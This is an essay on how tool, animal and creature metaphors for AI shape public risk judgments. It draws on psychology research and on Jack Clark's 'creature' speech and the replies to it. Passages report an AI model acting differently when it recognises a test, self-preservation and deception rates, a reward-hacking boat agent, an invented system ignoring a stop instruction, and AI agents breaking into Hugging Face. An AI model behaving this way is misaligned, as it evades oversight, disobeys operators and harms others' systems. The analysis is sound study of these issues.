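# Anthropomorphism in public talk about AI: how comparisons with tools, animals and creatures affect judgments of risk

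## How a comparison can change a judgment of risk

Some people who explain artificial intelligence (AI) to the public describe it as a tool that people make, pick up and put down. Others describe it as a creature with behaviour of its own, which its makers may not fully understand or control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has described the choice as one between a creature and a hammer.

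The consequences of a wrong comparison depend on which mistake the public makes. If AI is a tool but people take it for a creature, they will fear intentions that do not exist, and a company that sold a bad product may escape blame. People who take AI for a tool when it behaves more like a creature will leave it unsupervised and assume that it stops when told to.

Either mistake can also affect laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which collects 55 comparisons for AI, points out that calling AI a "product" makes product safety rules seem a natural fit, though those rules may miss risks that arise during development. Comparisons have also influenced research programmes. The review recounts that Marxist-Leninist philosophers in the Soviet Union rejected the comparison of man to machine, and that Soviet science came to treat computers solely as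 tools to think with. The United States later put $1 billion into a programme for "machines that think".

Neither description settles how dangerous AI is. A chainsaw is a tool and a hamster is a creature.

### What counts as anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intention, understanding or feeling, to something that is not human. A person who thinks that a chatbot is sulking is anthropomorphizing it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) uses a different word, zoomorphism, for likening AI to an animal. Comparing AI to a wolf suggests that it has appetites and habits, but not that it can keep a promise or tell a lie. Comparisons with creatures mostly begin as zoomorphism, but speakers easily start giving the creature human traits, especially when it is an alien and they can imagine its mind however they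 like.

Phillips and de Visser use "humanlikeness" for features that a designer builds in to mimic people, such as a face, and "anthropomorphism" for what happens in the observer's mind. They imagine a robot that has eyes and moves away when a person approaches. One observer concludes that the robot is frightened and another that it is politely making room, although its design and movement are the same in both cases. Someone who knows that the robot doesn't see with its eyes, and that they are there to put people at ease, may attribute no traits to it.

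Wording alone can have a similar effect, without a face or voice. A journalist who writes that a program "decided" to delete a file has described what may be very simple software in human terms. Public arguments also tend to confuse three kinds of statement. "AI is a creature" is an explicit comparison. "The model thinks" makes no explicit comparison but uses a verb that describes human mental life. "AI could cause a catastrophe" is a warning, which a speaker can give in the language of tools, creatures or plain statistics. When people confuse these statements, someone who objects to a verb seems to be denying a danger, and someone who warns of a danger seems to be claiming that machines have feelings.

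### How an analogy carries a conclusion with it

An analogy applies relations known from one thing to another, and a metaphor does the same without the word "like". In the most influential account of how this works, *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner calls the familiar thing the base and the unfamiliar thing the target. In the stock comparison of the atom to a small solar system, the solar system is the base and the atom is the target.

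A listener who hears that an atom is like the solar system first matches the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. The listener then carries over relations between the parts, such as small bodies circling a large one, but not features of the parts themselves, such as the sun's yellow color. Of the many relations that could carry over, people prefer those that form a connected system of causes, such as the attraction that keeps the planets in their orbits, to unconnected facts.

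The next step matters most for judgments of risk. When the listener knows something about the base that belongs to this system of causes, but has no matching knowledge of the target, they fill the gap from the base. Gentner (2025) calls these additions candidate inferences in *Analogy*, her entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They are only candidates because the mapping doesn't involve checking them against the target. The mapping rules depend on the structure of the listener's knowledge, not its content, so a listener can map a poor comparison as easily as a good one. For example, generations of schoolchildren have had to unlearn the false idea that an atom's electrons travel in neat orbits like planets.

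A comparison also tends to make people overlook features of an AI system that are missing from the thing it is compared to. For example, people who compare an AI system to a dog may not consider that a company can run ten thousand copies of the system at once, because nothing they know about dogs would suggest it.

Lawyers have noticed that the choice of comparison can help their case. The Institute for Law & AI describes lawsuits over image generators in which the plaintiffs called the systems sophisticated collage tools that hold compressed copies of the pictures used in training. If the comparison is right, copying has clearly taken place. Critics answered that the systems store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Under that comparison, copyright law either does not cover the training or permits it as fair use. Each side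 based its legal conclusion on its comparison. Psychologists have tested whether comparisons sway ordinary readers as easily, using descriptions of crime as a "beast" or as a "virus".

### One event, three descriptions

An invented case illustrates the mechanism with AI. A company sets an AI system to delete old files from its servers. An operator types an instruction to stop, but for reasons not yet known, the system continues for eleven minutes and deletes another four hundred files.

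One commentator compares the system to a hammer whose head flew off in mid-swing. Another compares it to a badly trained dog that keeps chasing the ball while its owner whistles. A manager at the company says it behaved like an employee who heard an order and ignored it.

| Description | Control | Surprise | Remedy | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hammer | The user has full control, except for the defect | A fault, which will recur under the same conditions | Repair, recall or redesign | The manufacturer |
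| Badly trained dog | The owner has partial control, through training and a leash | Normal now and then, since dogs have urges | Retrain it, or keep it on a shorter leash | The owner |
| Disobedient employee | The manager has control only while the employee goes along | A choice, with a reason behind it | Ask for the reason, then discipline or dismiss | The employee, and the employer who answers for staff |

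Each of these descriptions suggests a cause that the story left out, without adding any facts. The hammer fits if the stop instruction sat in a queue behind the deletions. The dog fits better if training had rewarded finished jobs so heavily that an interruption carried little weight. The employee fits better if the system produced a written plan that mentioned the instruction and gave reasons for continuing, although such a plan would not show that the system understood the order as a person would. An engineer with access to the records could find out which of these happened, but a newspaper reader cannot and will probably infer the cause from the comparison.

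The liability column lists everyday intuitions; actual law is more complicated and varies by country. Of the three comparisons, only the employee one places part of the blame on the AI itself. That is a problem for anyone seeking compensation, because the AI has no money.

The comparisons also leave out different things. People don't give instructions to a hammer, so comparing an AI system to one leaves out the question of why an instruction failed. Comparing the system to a dog leaves out its ability to read and write. Most employees obey partly because they have a salary and a reputation to lose, so comparing the system to an employee implies that something similar restrains it.

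### When people see a mind in a machine

Readers bring their own tendency to anthropomorphise to these comparisons. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a three-factor theory of why this tendency varies so much that a person can plead with a printer one day and treat it as a machine the next. The first factor is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, and they reason from that knowledge when they meet something they don't understand. They anthropomorphise more when this knowledge comes to mind more easily and seems to fit better.

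Two motives also make people more likely to anthropomorphize. The first is the desire to understand and predict what is around them (effectance motivation). Treating a baffling object as an agent with goals gives them some basis for predicting what it will do. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. The second motive is the desire for company. People who lack a sense of connection to other humans are more likely to see human qualities in other things.

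A chatbot meets all three conditions fairly well because it answers in fluent sentences, most of its users don't know how it produces them, and it is available even in the middle of the night.

The point about unpredictability applies to the case of the deleted files. People have a reason to wonder about a system's mind when it carries on after the operator tells it to stop, but not when it stops. So we should expect them to compare it to a dog or an employee more often when there is a risk to judge than when everything works.

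*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) infers from *On seeing human* that people with little experience of AI should be the most open to suggestion. It reasons that they have no mechanical picture of how AI works, so they should adopt whichever picture the wording gives them. Experienced users already have a picture and should be harder to sway. If this is right, comparisons have the most influence on the general public, the audience they are meant for.

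### Agency and experience

Saying that someone sees a mind in a machine is vague, because people distinguish between kinds of mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters two at a time, including adults, a baby, a fetus, a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, visitors answered one question about all 78 possible pairs, such as which of the two is more able to feel pain. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments. The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters.

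The capacities fell into two groups. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others, and accounted for 8%. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency but little experience. They gave the fetus little agency and a middling score on experience, according to *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Harvard's own account of the study.

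This matters for risk because it is linked to moral judgment. Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. The answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) and only weakly with experience (0.22). When the question was which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). People hold agents responsible and feel protective towards things that can suffer. Describing AI as having plans and goals should therefore invite blame and wariness, while describing it as having feelings should invite sympathy.

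These correlations rest on thirteen characters, only one of which was a machine, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The number of dimensions is also in dispute. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) call the two-part conclusion premature because it may capture how people tell different beings apart rather than how they divide up mental life. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) note that other researchers have found one dimension, or three. Their own work uses two related ideas, autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). The rough division between doing and feeling is enough for explaining how comparisons work.

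### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists who study risk have long known that public fear of a hazard does not track the number of deaths it causes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues had members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands rate thirty activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine characteristics of risk. The ratings clustered into two factors, dread and unknown risk. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) made these factors widely known. Dread covers hazards that people feel are catastrophic, fatal and beyond their control. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show effects and poorly understood by science or by those exposed.

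Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants who judged risk gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others against it. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. The two factors still explained the ratings, but dread had more influence than before, and lack of control and involuntary exposure now contributed more to dread.

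The tool and creature comparisons differ in how much control they suggest people have over AI, so it matters how perceived control relates to dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that for half of the risks it examined, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a factor separate from dread. A comparison that makes AI seem uncontrollable might therefore make people feel they have no say without making them dread it.

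In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) had 300 Italian workers rate seven digital hazards in April 2025. The workers rated generative AI near the bottom for overall risk, alongside internet browsing and well below malware and identity theft, even though they rated it high on both dread and unfamiliarity. On a simple reading of Slovic, those two ratings should have put it near the top. Across all seven hazards, perceived riskiness rose with dread but was only weakly related to unfamiliarity. The questionnaire defined generative AI by products such as ChatGPT and DALL·E, so many of the workers were probably rating something they already used. Even so, it seems unwise to assume that making AI sound strange is enough to make it sound dangerous.

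All of these studies measure perceived danger rather than actual danger. The ratings alone therefore can't show whether a comparison that raises them is correcting complacency or causing needless fear.

### What the theories predict

Together, these theories give reasons to expect that comparing AI to a creature makes it seem more dangerous. Readers know that animals do not always obey, and on Gentner's account they will carry that relation over to AI even if nobody states it. AI then seems like a hazard that nobody fully controls, which increases dread. The comparison also attributes some agency to AI, which makes AI itself seem a possible source of harm. The effect should depend a good deal on the kind of creature. Aliens and wild animals are unpredictable and unfamiliar, unlike a family dog, and calling AI a loyal sheepdog may well reassure people more than comparing it to a tool such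 as a chainsaw.

Comparing an AI to a friendly human, such as a helpful colleague or a patient tutor, might make it seem less dangerous. The comparison makes something strange seem familiar, suggests a capacity for warmth, and draws attention to usefulness. The attention to usefulness may matter more than it seems to. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a consistent pattern in research on technologies from nuclear energy to modified food, in which people see more useful technologies as safer and riskier ones as less beneficial. If an AI is described as a tutor, praise for its lessons could therefore make it seem harmless, although good lessons are not evidence that it is.

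The same comparison can also make AI seem riskier, because a colleague has more agency than a dog and can scheme, which a dog cannot. The theories do not establish which effect is stronger. They are also consistent with a passing comparison having very little effect on people who have already made up their minds about AI.

All of this is prediction, because Gentner, Gray and Slovic did not vary how a text describes AI and then measure what readers feared. A suitable test is a framing experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of one text and answer the same questions. The prediction about creatures is wrong if readers of the creature version rate AI no more dangerous than readers of the tool version do. The prediction about friendly comparisons is wrong if describing AI as a helpful colleague alarms people as much as describing it as an unexplained machine.

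## The case for describing AI as a creature

Jack Clark argued for describing AI as a creature in a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published the text on October 13, 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) begins with a childhood memory. In the dark, he mistook shapes in his bedroom for creatures that meant him harm. When he turned on the light, he found a pile of clothes on a chair, or a lampshade.

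Clark ends the story differently for AI. When people turn on the light, they find real creatures, which are "powerful and somewhat unpredictable" AI systems. He says that some people insist they see only a pile of clothes and want the light off again, and that some of them are spending a great deal of money to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. He concludes that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

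The story alone doesn't show that AI is a creature, because someone who thinks AI is a tool would tell it with the original ending. Clark needs reasons to believe that the light shows a creature, and he gives them later in the speech.

### Grown rather than made

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. The developers of a language model choose a general design and a huge collection of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output improves. Nobody picks the individual numbers or can tell from them everything the model will do, so developers run tests to learn how it behaves. Clark calls AI "more akin to something grown than something made" because developers set up the right conditions for something too complex for them to have designed.

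This is the soundest part of his argument because it accurately describes how companies produce these systems. It explains how a company can be surprised by its own product and why a language model is harder to repair than a faulty hammer, since an engineer can't open the model and correct the bad line of code.

But many things grow without being creatures in the sense Clark needs. Farmers grow tomatoes and laboratories grow crystals, and in both cases the grower controls the conditions better than the result. Comparing AI to things that grow can also mislead, because a weed grows without anyone's help, while an AI model grows only as long as a company pays for the computers. Clark himself mentions tens of billions of dollars spent that year on data centres for training AI.

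A critic on X, quoted in Ingram's *Should we be afraid of AI?*, objected that language models are "precisely engineered tools working as intended". The critic wrote that they predict the next token (a word or part of one), and that nobody calls air travel or the stock market mystical just because no single person can predict it. The stock market comparison is a good one, but the claim about engineering is weaker, because developers choose what the model is trained to predict but do not choose the many behaviours that training produces.

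### The hammer that talks

Clark's hammer is easy to misread as the tool that he sets against the creature. In fact he asks the audience to imagine a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" It is a tool that has stopped behaving like one. His point is about change: companies set out to make tools, and as they made larger ones, the tools began to show signs of awareness of what they were. (Clark later said that AI is like a factory of many things.)

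The image is funny because nothing in a hammer could produce speech. It is much less surprising for a language model to produce the sentence "I am an AI model", because its training text contains a lot of writing about AI and companies train their chatbots to identify themselves correctly. So Clark needs evidence of something beyond self-description, and he points to a model that Anthropic had released a few weeks earlier.

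### Signs that a model recognises a test

The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the evidence is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a technical report released with it. Clark says the model showed a jump in "situational awareness", which here means that its behaviour reflects correct information about its own circumstances, in particular that someone is testing it. Fortune (2025) quotes an example from a test of whether the model would simply go along with a user's political views. The model's reply included "I think you're testing me".

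Two outside organisations measured how often this happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 through invented scenarios, including some in which the model learned that it would be replaced. It mentioned being in an evaluation, unprompted, 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1, two earlier Anthropic models. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, found unambiguous references to testing 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports about 13% for this kind of behaviour. The rates depend heavily on the tests, and AISI warned that its own rates don't show how often this would happen in normal use.

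Other results in the system card fit the creature comparison less well. Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than its predecessors to mention that it was being tested, but AISI found no sign that it was better at recognising tests. When AISI directly asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the earlier models. Transformer points out that many of the scenarios were so contrived that a person familiar with such tests would have spotted them too.

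Sonnet 4.5 also behaved better than earlier models, so if it is like a creature, it seems to be a fairly docile one. AISI saw it act to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts designed to elicit misconduct such as blackmail, and Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice.

Unfortunately, the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and Apollo could not rule this out as a reason it deceived less. According to Transformer, Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal patterns linked to this recognition, and misbehaviour rose in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspects a fairly harmless explanation, that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. Even so, a safety test is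 less useful if the product behaves differently during the test.

That problem can also arise in an ordinary machine. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas Anthropic says its model's awareness of evaluations emerged during training. The system card therefore supports Clark's claim that companies grow these systems without fully understanding them, but it gives much less support to the claim that the result is a creature.

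### The boat that never finished the race

Clark's other main example is from December 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both worked at OpenAI. They described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Their team was training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program's behaviour to earn more reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. The team assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

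The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

In 2016 Clark and Amodei explained this as a misspecified reward. The researchers had rewarded the agent for its score, which was a poor stand-in for winning. Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could learn from recordings of human players, from occasional human feedback, or from experience with other racing games. They said that such behaviour breaks the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable, and warned that the same fault might one day be dangerous. They made the whole argument without comparing the agent to a living thing.

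In Clark's more dramatic 2025 retelling, the boat sets itself on fire so that it can reach the target again, and he calls it "willing" to keep doing so. The boat did the same thing in both versions, but the fire that was first a mishap is now close to a sacrifice. He draws much the same lesson, that a chatbot trained to be helpful may pursue something that only roughly matches helpfulness. As an example, he describes a friend who has manic episodes and announces plans to sell everything he owns and leave the state. Clark tells him to sleep on it, but says a modern AI system would tell the friend that he was absolutely right.

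A writer can therefore call AI unpredictable without calling it a creature. Amodei (2025) gave another example a week after the essay came out, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Discussing political bias in ordinary business language, he wrote that developers are "never fully in control" of what their models produce.

"Creature" can suggest, though, that a system's surprising behavior serves a goal. People who hear only that a system is unpredictable may expect random faults, like those of an old car, and keep a backup. The boat's method was a surprise, but it went after points the whole time, much as a raccoon will try one way after another of getting into a bin. People who expect that kind of behavior will also check the safeguards for weaknesses.

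This is probably the best reason to use the comparison, but there are other ways to make the same point. A school judged on exam results will teach to the exam, and most people understand why without thinking of the school as an animal. The word "mysterious" doesn't help explain the boat's behavior, because Clark and Amodei knew why it was going in circles.

### Whether sentience is "load-bearing"

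In a preamble he added to the published speech, Clark recounts an audience member asking whether his argument depended on AI systems being truly self-aware and sentient. He answered that this was "not load-bearing at all". He is frightened because something very complex is happening inside the systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. He says that whether a system is self-aware or only acting like a person makes no difference to his feelings or his policy ideas.

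Most of the essay is consistent with this. A system can be grown, chase the wrong reward or help to program its successor without feeling anything. His policy requests don't depend on sentience either. He wants the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and publish what they know about systems that pursue the wrong goals.

But in the passage on Sonnet 4.5, Clark writes that the pile of clothes is beginning to move and that he is "sure it is coming to life". He had already made his point about behaviour with the moving clothes, so "coming to life" adds only the idea that the preamble had set aside, though a generous reader will take it as a flourish that completes the bedroom story. The setting is also odd, because Clark says he is staring at the pile in the dark, where the child in his own story made the mistake.

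A later passage is harder to excuse because its reasoning relies on self-awareness. Clark writes that the system now beginning to design its successor is "increasingly self-aware" and will therefore "surely" come to think, independently of people, about how it might want to be designed. He immediately adds that this doesn't happen today and says only that he can't rule it out. He could make the argument without claiming self-awareness. If a system has accurate information about itself, and training has given it goals of some kind, it might favour changes to its successor that serve those goals. That would be worrying even if the system felt nothing, but "surely" is too strong for a possibility that would still need to be tested.

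Not all readers kept to the preamble. Marginal Revolution's *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back*, a sympathetic blog post, called it "a fact" that AI systems are becoming self-aware, but left open whether they are sentient. Another user whom Ingram mentions compared Clark to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had claimed three years earlier that his company's AI was sentient. Others disliked the writing. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* complained of "tortured analogies", and The Stack called the essay "rambling". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought the essay was a good indicator of what many people inside the AI companies believe.

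### The charge of fear-mongering

The most consequential reply came the next day from David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) confirms that Sacks was answering a post in which Clark called AI a creature.

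Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, a charge he repeated in August 2026. As Fortune (2026) explains it, he meant that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and so gets rid of its competitors. The term usually means that an industry gains control of its regulators.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and expressed its differences in a "substantive, fact-forward way". That may be true of its policy papers, but it is an odd description of the bedroom story. Amodei's statement, published on October 21, did not mention Sacks or creatures. He said that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, requires only the largest developers to publish their safety protocols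 and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer on SB 53, since a law that doesn't apply to small companies can hardly burden them with paperwork. Sacks has a better case on state regulation in general. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it feared fifty different sets of rules, and that Anthropic opposed it as "too blunt". Anthropic says it would prefer a single national standard, but it was not willing to wait for one.

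Anthropic's motives are much harder to judge. 404 Media, which has little sympathy for either side, says that many critics of the industry share Sacks's suspicion, because talk of frightening AI makes the companies that build it seem more powerful and valuable. It adds that Sacks has his own business interests. Clark had already made a similar accusation in his essay, saying that people were paying to spread the idea of AI as a tool. If self-interest discredits either comparison, it discredits both, so it doesn't help the public tell which is accurate.

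Sacks's charge also depends less on Clark calling AI a creature than it seems to. Sacks could have made the same complaint if Clark had given a plain warning and Anthropic had backed the same law. The wording matters to the charge only if calling AI a creature frightens people more than a plain warning does, which experiments would have to test.

### The danger of too little anthropomorphism

Clark describes AI as an alien creature that nobody understands. In August and September 2026, others defended a more human picture of AI in a quarrel over how to describe a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The quarrel started with an account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called successive groups of agents "civilizations" (Gizmodo, *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, 2026).

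*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) collects many of the posts that followed. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wrote on September 1 that there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He argued that AI models act in many humanlike ways, and that people who think of them just as tools will imagine them to be more "inert, passive, and dumb" than they are. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon had made a similar argument two days earlier. He granted that human terms lead to some bad abstractions, but thought that avoiding them no matter what had become the greater danger. He thought that picturing "guys living in computers" will probably prepare people for the future better than the alternatives.

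The invented case of the deleted files illustrates their argument. An operator who thinks of the system as a hammer types the stop instruction and goes to lunch, because a hammer does nothing once you put it down. One who thinks of it as an employee may wait to check that the instruction got through.

The blogger Sean Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026) that treating AI systems as human-like is the better way to predict what they will do. His example is the chess program Stockfish. Saying that Stockfish is trying to protect its king explains a move better than saying that it is multiplying numbers, and nobody who says this believes that Stockfish has feelings. People talk about companies in the same way when they say that Amazon wants something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had intentions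 because doing so helps us make sense of its behaviour.

Goedecke cites the break-in as evidence. Some agents planned while others carried out the plans, some worked on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit, and some argued or refused to cooperate. He says this is familiar to anyone who expects human-like behaviour, whereas people who think of the agents as mere programs need a separate explanation for each part. He adds that in April 2025 sceptics were still mocking the idea of working AI agents. He concedes that this criticism is partly unfair, since a system can be capable without being human-like.

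Clark and Goedecke both want the public to stop thinking of AI as inert, but their arguments are hard to reconcile. Clark says that AI is mysterious and that nobody can fully predict it, while Goedecke says that we can predict it fairly well by asking what a person would do. A listener who accepts Clark's picture should therefore have little confidence in Goedecke's method. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory also gives a reason for caution, because it implies that people will explain a baffling thing in human terms whether or not those explanations are good.

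Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* draws the opposite conclusion from the same event. Anyone with a human conscience would have balked at the break-in, but the agents did not pause. The column argues that if we assume machines have our motives, we get "blindsided" by what really drives them. Someone who pictured the agents as guys living in computers might have predicted the teamwork, but would probably also have expected some of them to worry about going to prison.

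Goedecke lists the human traits that appeared and leaves out those that didn't, which is easy to do in hindsight. In a fairer test, people would write down their predictions before a new system is released. One group would reason from what a person would do and another from what the training rewarded, and researchers would compare how often each group was right.

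## The case for describing AI as a tool

Clark and Goedecke both think that people expect too little of AI. Some computer scientists have long worried that people expect too much of it. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticized researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called these names "wishful mnemonics". Such a name is meant to remind the programmer what the code does, but it describes only what the programmer hopes the code will do.

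The habit of referring to parts of a program by their purposes came from ordinary programming, where McDermott thought it was useful. TurnTrout's *Danger of suggestive terminology* quotes him calling it "liberating and enlightening". If a programmer names a routine SORT and it doesn't sort, somebody will soon notice. A routine named UNDERSTAND is harder to check, because people don't agree on what understanding would look like in a program.

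McDermott suggested naming the routine "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. Until he can, the researcher is "merely begging the question", or assuming what needs proof, and he misleads himself more than anyone else.

Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, extends the complaint to tests in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers name a benchmark (a standard test) after the skill they hope it measures, a program beats the human score, and the press reports that computers are getting better than humans at reading. AI systems have improved greatly since 2021, but a high score still shows only what the test measures, which may not be the skill it is named after.

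### Eight kinds of misleading words

The linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie apply McDermott's complaint to the way everyone now talks about AI in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They argue that writers should describe these systems by what people use them to do, often by stating what goes in and what comes out. They would say that a program is "good for" transcribing speech rather than "good at" it, because "good at" suggests a skill, while "good for" invites the reader to ask who uses the program and why.

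In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend replacements for misleading words to a general audience. With a third researcher, they sorted the misleading words into eight categories, which Glessmer (2026) summarises in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing “AI*.

| Category | Misleading wording | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
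| Thinking | image recognition | image labeling |
| Products of thinking | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles | none |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor, co-creator | a description of what the system does |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
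| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

Bender and Inie offer no replacement for emotional words because they think the only accurate thing to say about a computer's feelings is that it has none. But people who write that a model "struggles" usually mean that its results are bad. *AnthroScore* (2024), which presents a way to measure anthropomorphism in text, suggests saying instead that the model's performance is poor.

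Some of the replacements are better than others. "The students used ChatGPT" is shorter than most alternatives and makes clear that the students are responsible for their homework. The replacement for "consumes data" removes the metaphor but doesn't mention the company that collected the data, even though one of Bender and Inie's main complaints is that anthropomorphic language hides who is responsible.

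"Undesirable output" is a proposed replacement for "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a chatbot. There is a good reason for the change, since the system produces true and false sentences in the same way and only the reader can tell them apart. But "undesirable output" also covers insults and replies in the wrong language. "False output" would avoid psychological language just as well and make clear what went wrong.

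Bender and Inie would also replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", though they concede that this doesn't fit everything sold as AI. For "AI agent", meaning software that connects a language model to other systems so that it can, say, book a flight, they propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They like it partly because the acronym, PUSM, sounds disgusting, and they invite better suggestions. A better name is probably needed, because calling all such software "unverified" assumes that this criticism is true of every system. Assuming failure in a name has the same fault as assuming success, which McDermott objected to.

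### The harms of human-like wording

Bender and Inie's most familiar worry is misplaced trust. Someone who sees that a chatbot writes well may conclude that it can also give medical advice. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites many user studies that link human-like impressions of AI with trust, reliance and emotional attachment.

That research does not show how much a journalist's choice of verb contributes. Some of it concerns the names and simulated personalities that designers give products. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) describes research in which people treated computers socially even when they knew they were dealing with software. So a reader could learn from a carefully worded article that a chatbot has no feelings and still thank it. On wording, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI”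 to Probabilistic Automation*, concluded from an experiment that human-like descriptions may affect different groups differently.

Bender and Inie also point out that people who often use chatbots for romantic conversation report more depression and lower satisfaction with life. But unhappy people may be more likely to look for a romantic chatbot. Even if the chatbots do cause the unhappiness, their repeated declarations of love are a more likely reason than newspaper articles that call them companions.

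The argument about responsibility is stronger, partly because it doesn't depend on readers' psychology. Brookings points out that "AI makes a decision" conflates two events: software produces an output, and a person or institution decides to act on it. It recommends that laws reserve "decide" for the human or institutional act. A law should say that a particular contractor uses a face-matching program with defined thresholds, which a particular developer trained on specified data, rather than that "AI verifies identity". Someone wrongly turned away then knows which companies to complain about. Experiments can test whether human-like wording also changes whom ordinary readers blame.

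Precise wording helps buyers too. Brookings gives the example of a contract for a system that can "see an apple". Under that wording, the supplier could deliver a system that detects apples only on white tablecloths. A better contract would define the lighting and other image conditions, and how many errors the buyer will accept.

Some critics think even "tool" is too favorable a term. Glessmer plans to say "AI products" instead, because companies sell these systems for profit rather than giving them away for the good of humanity. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also want people to describe generative AI systems as "products—not people". They argue that human-like talk lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

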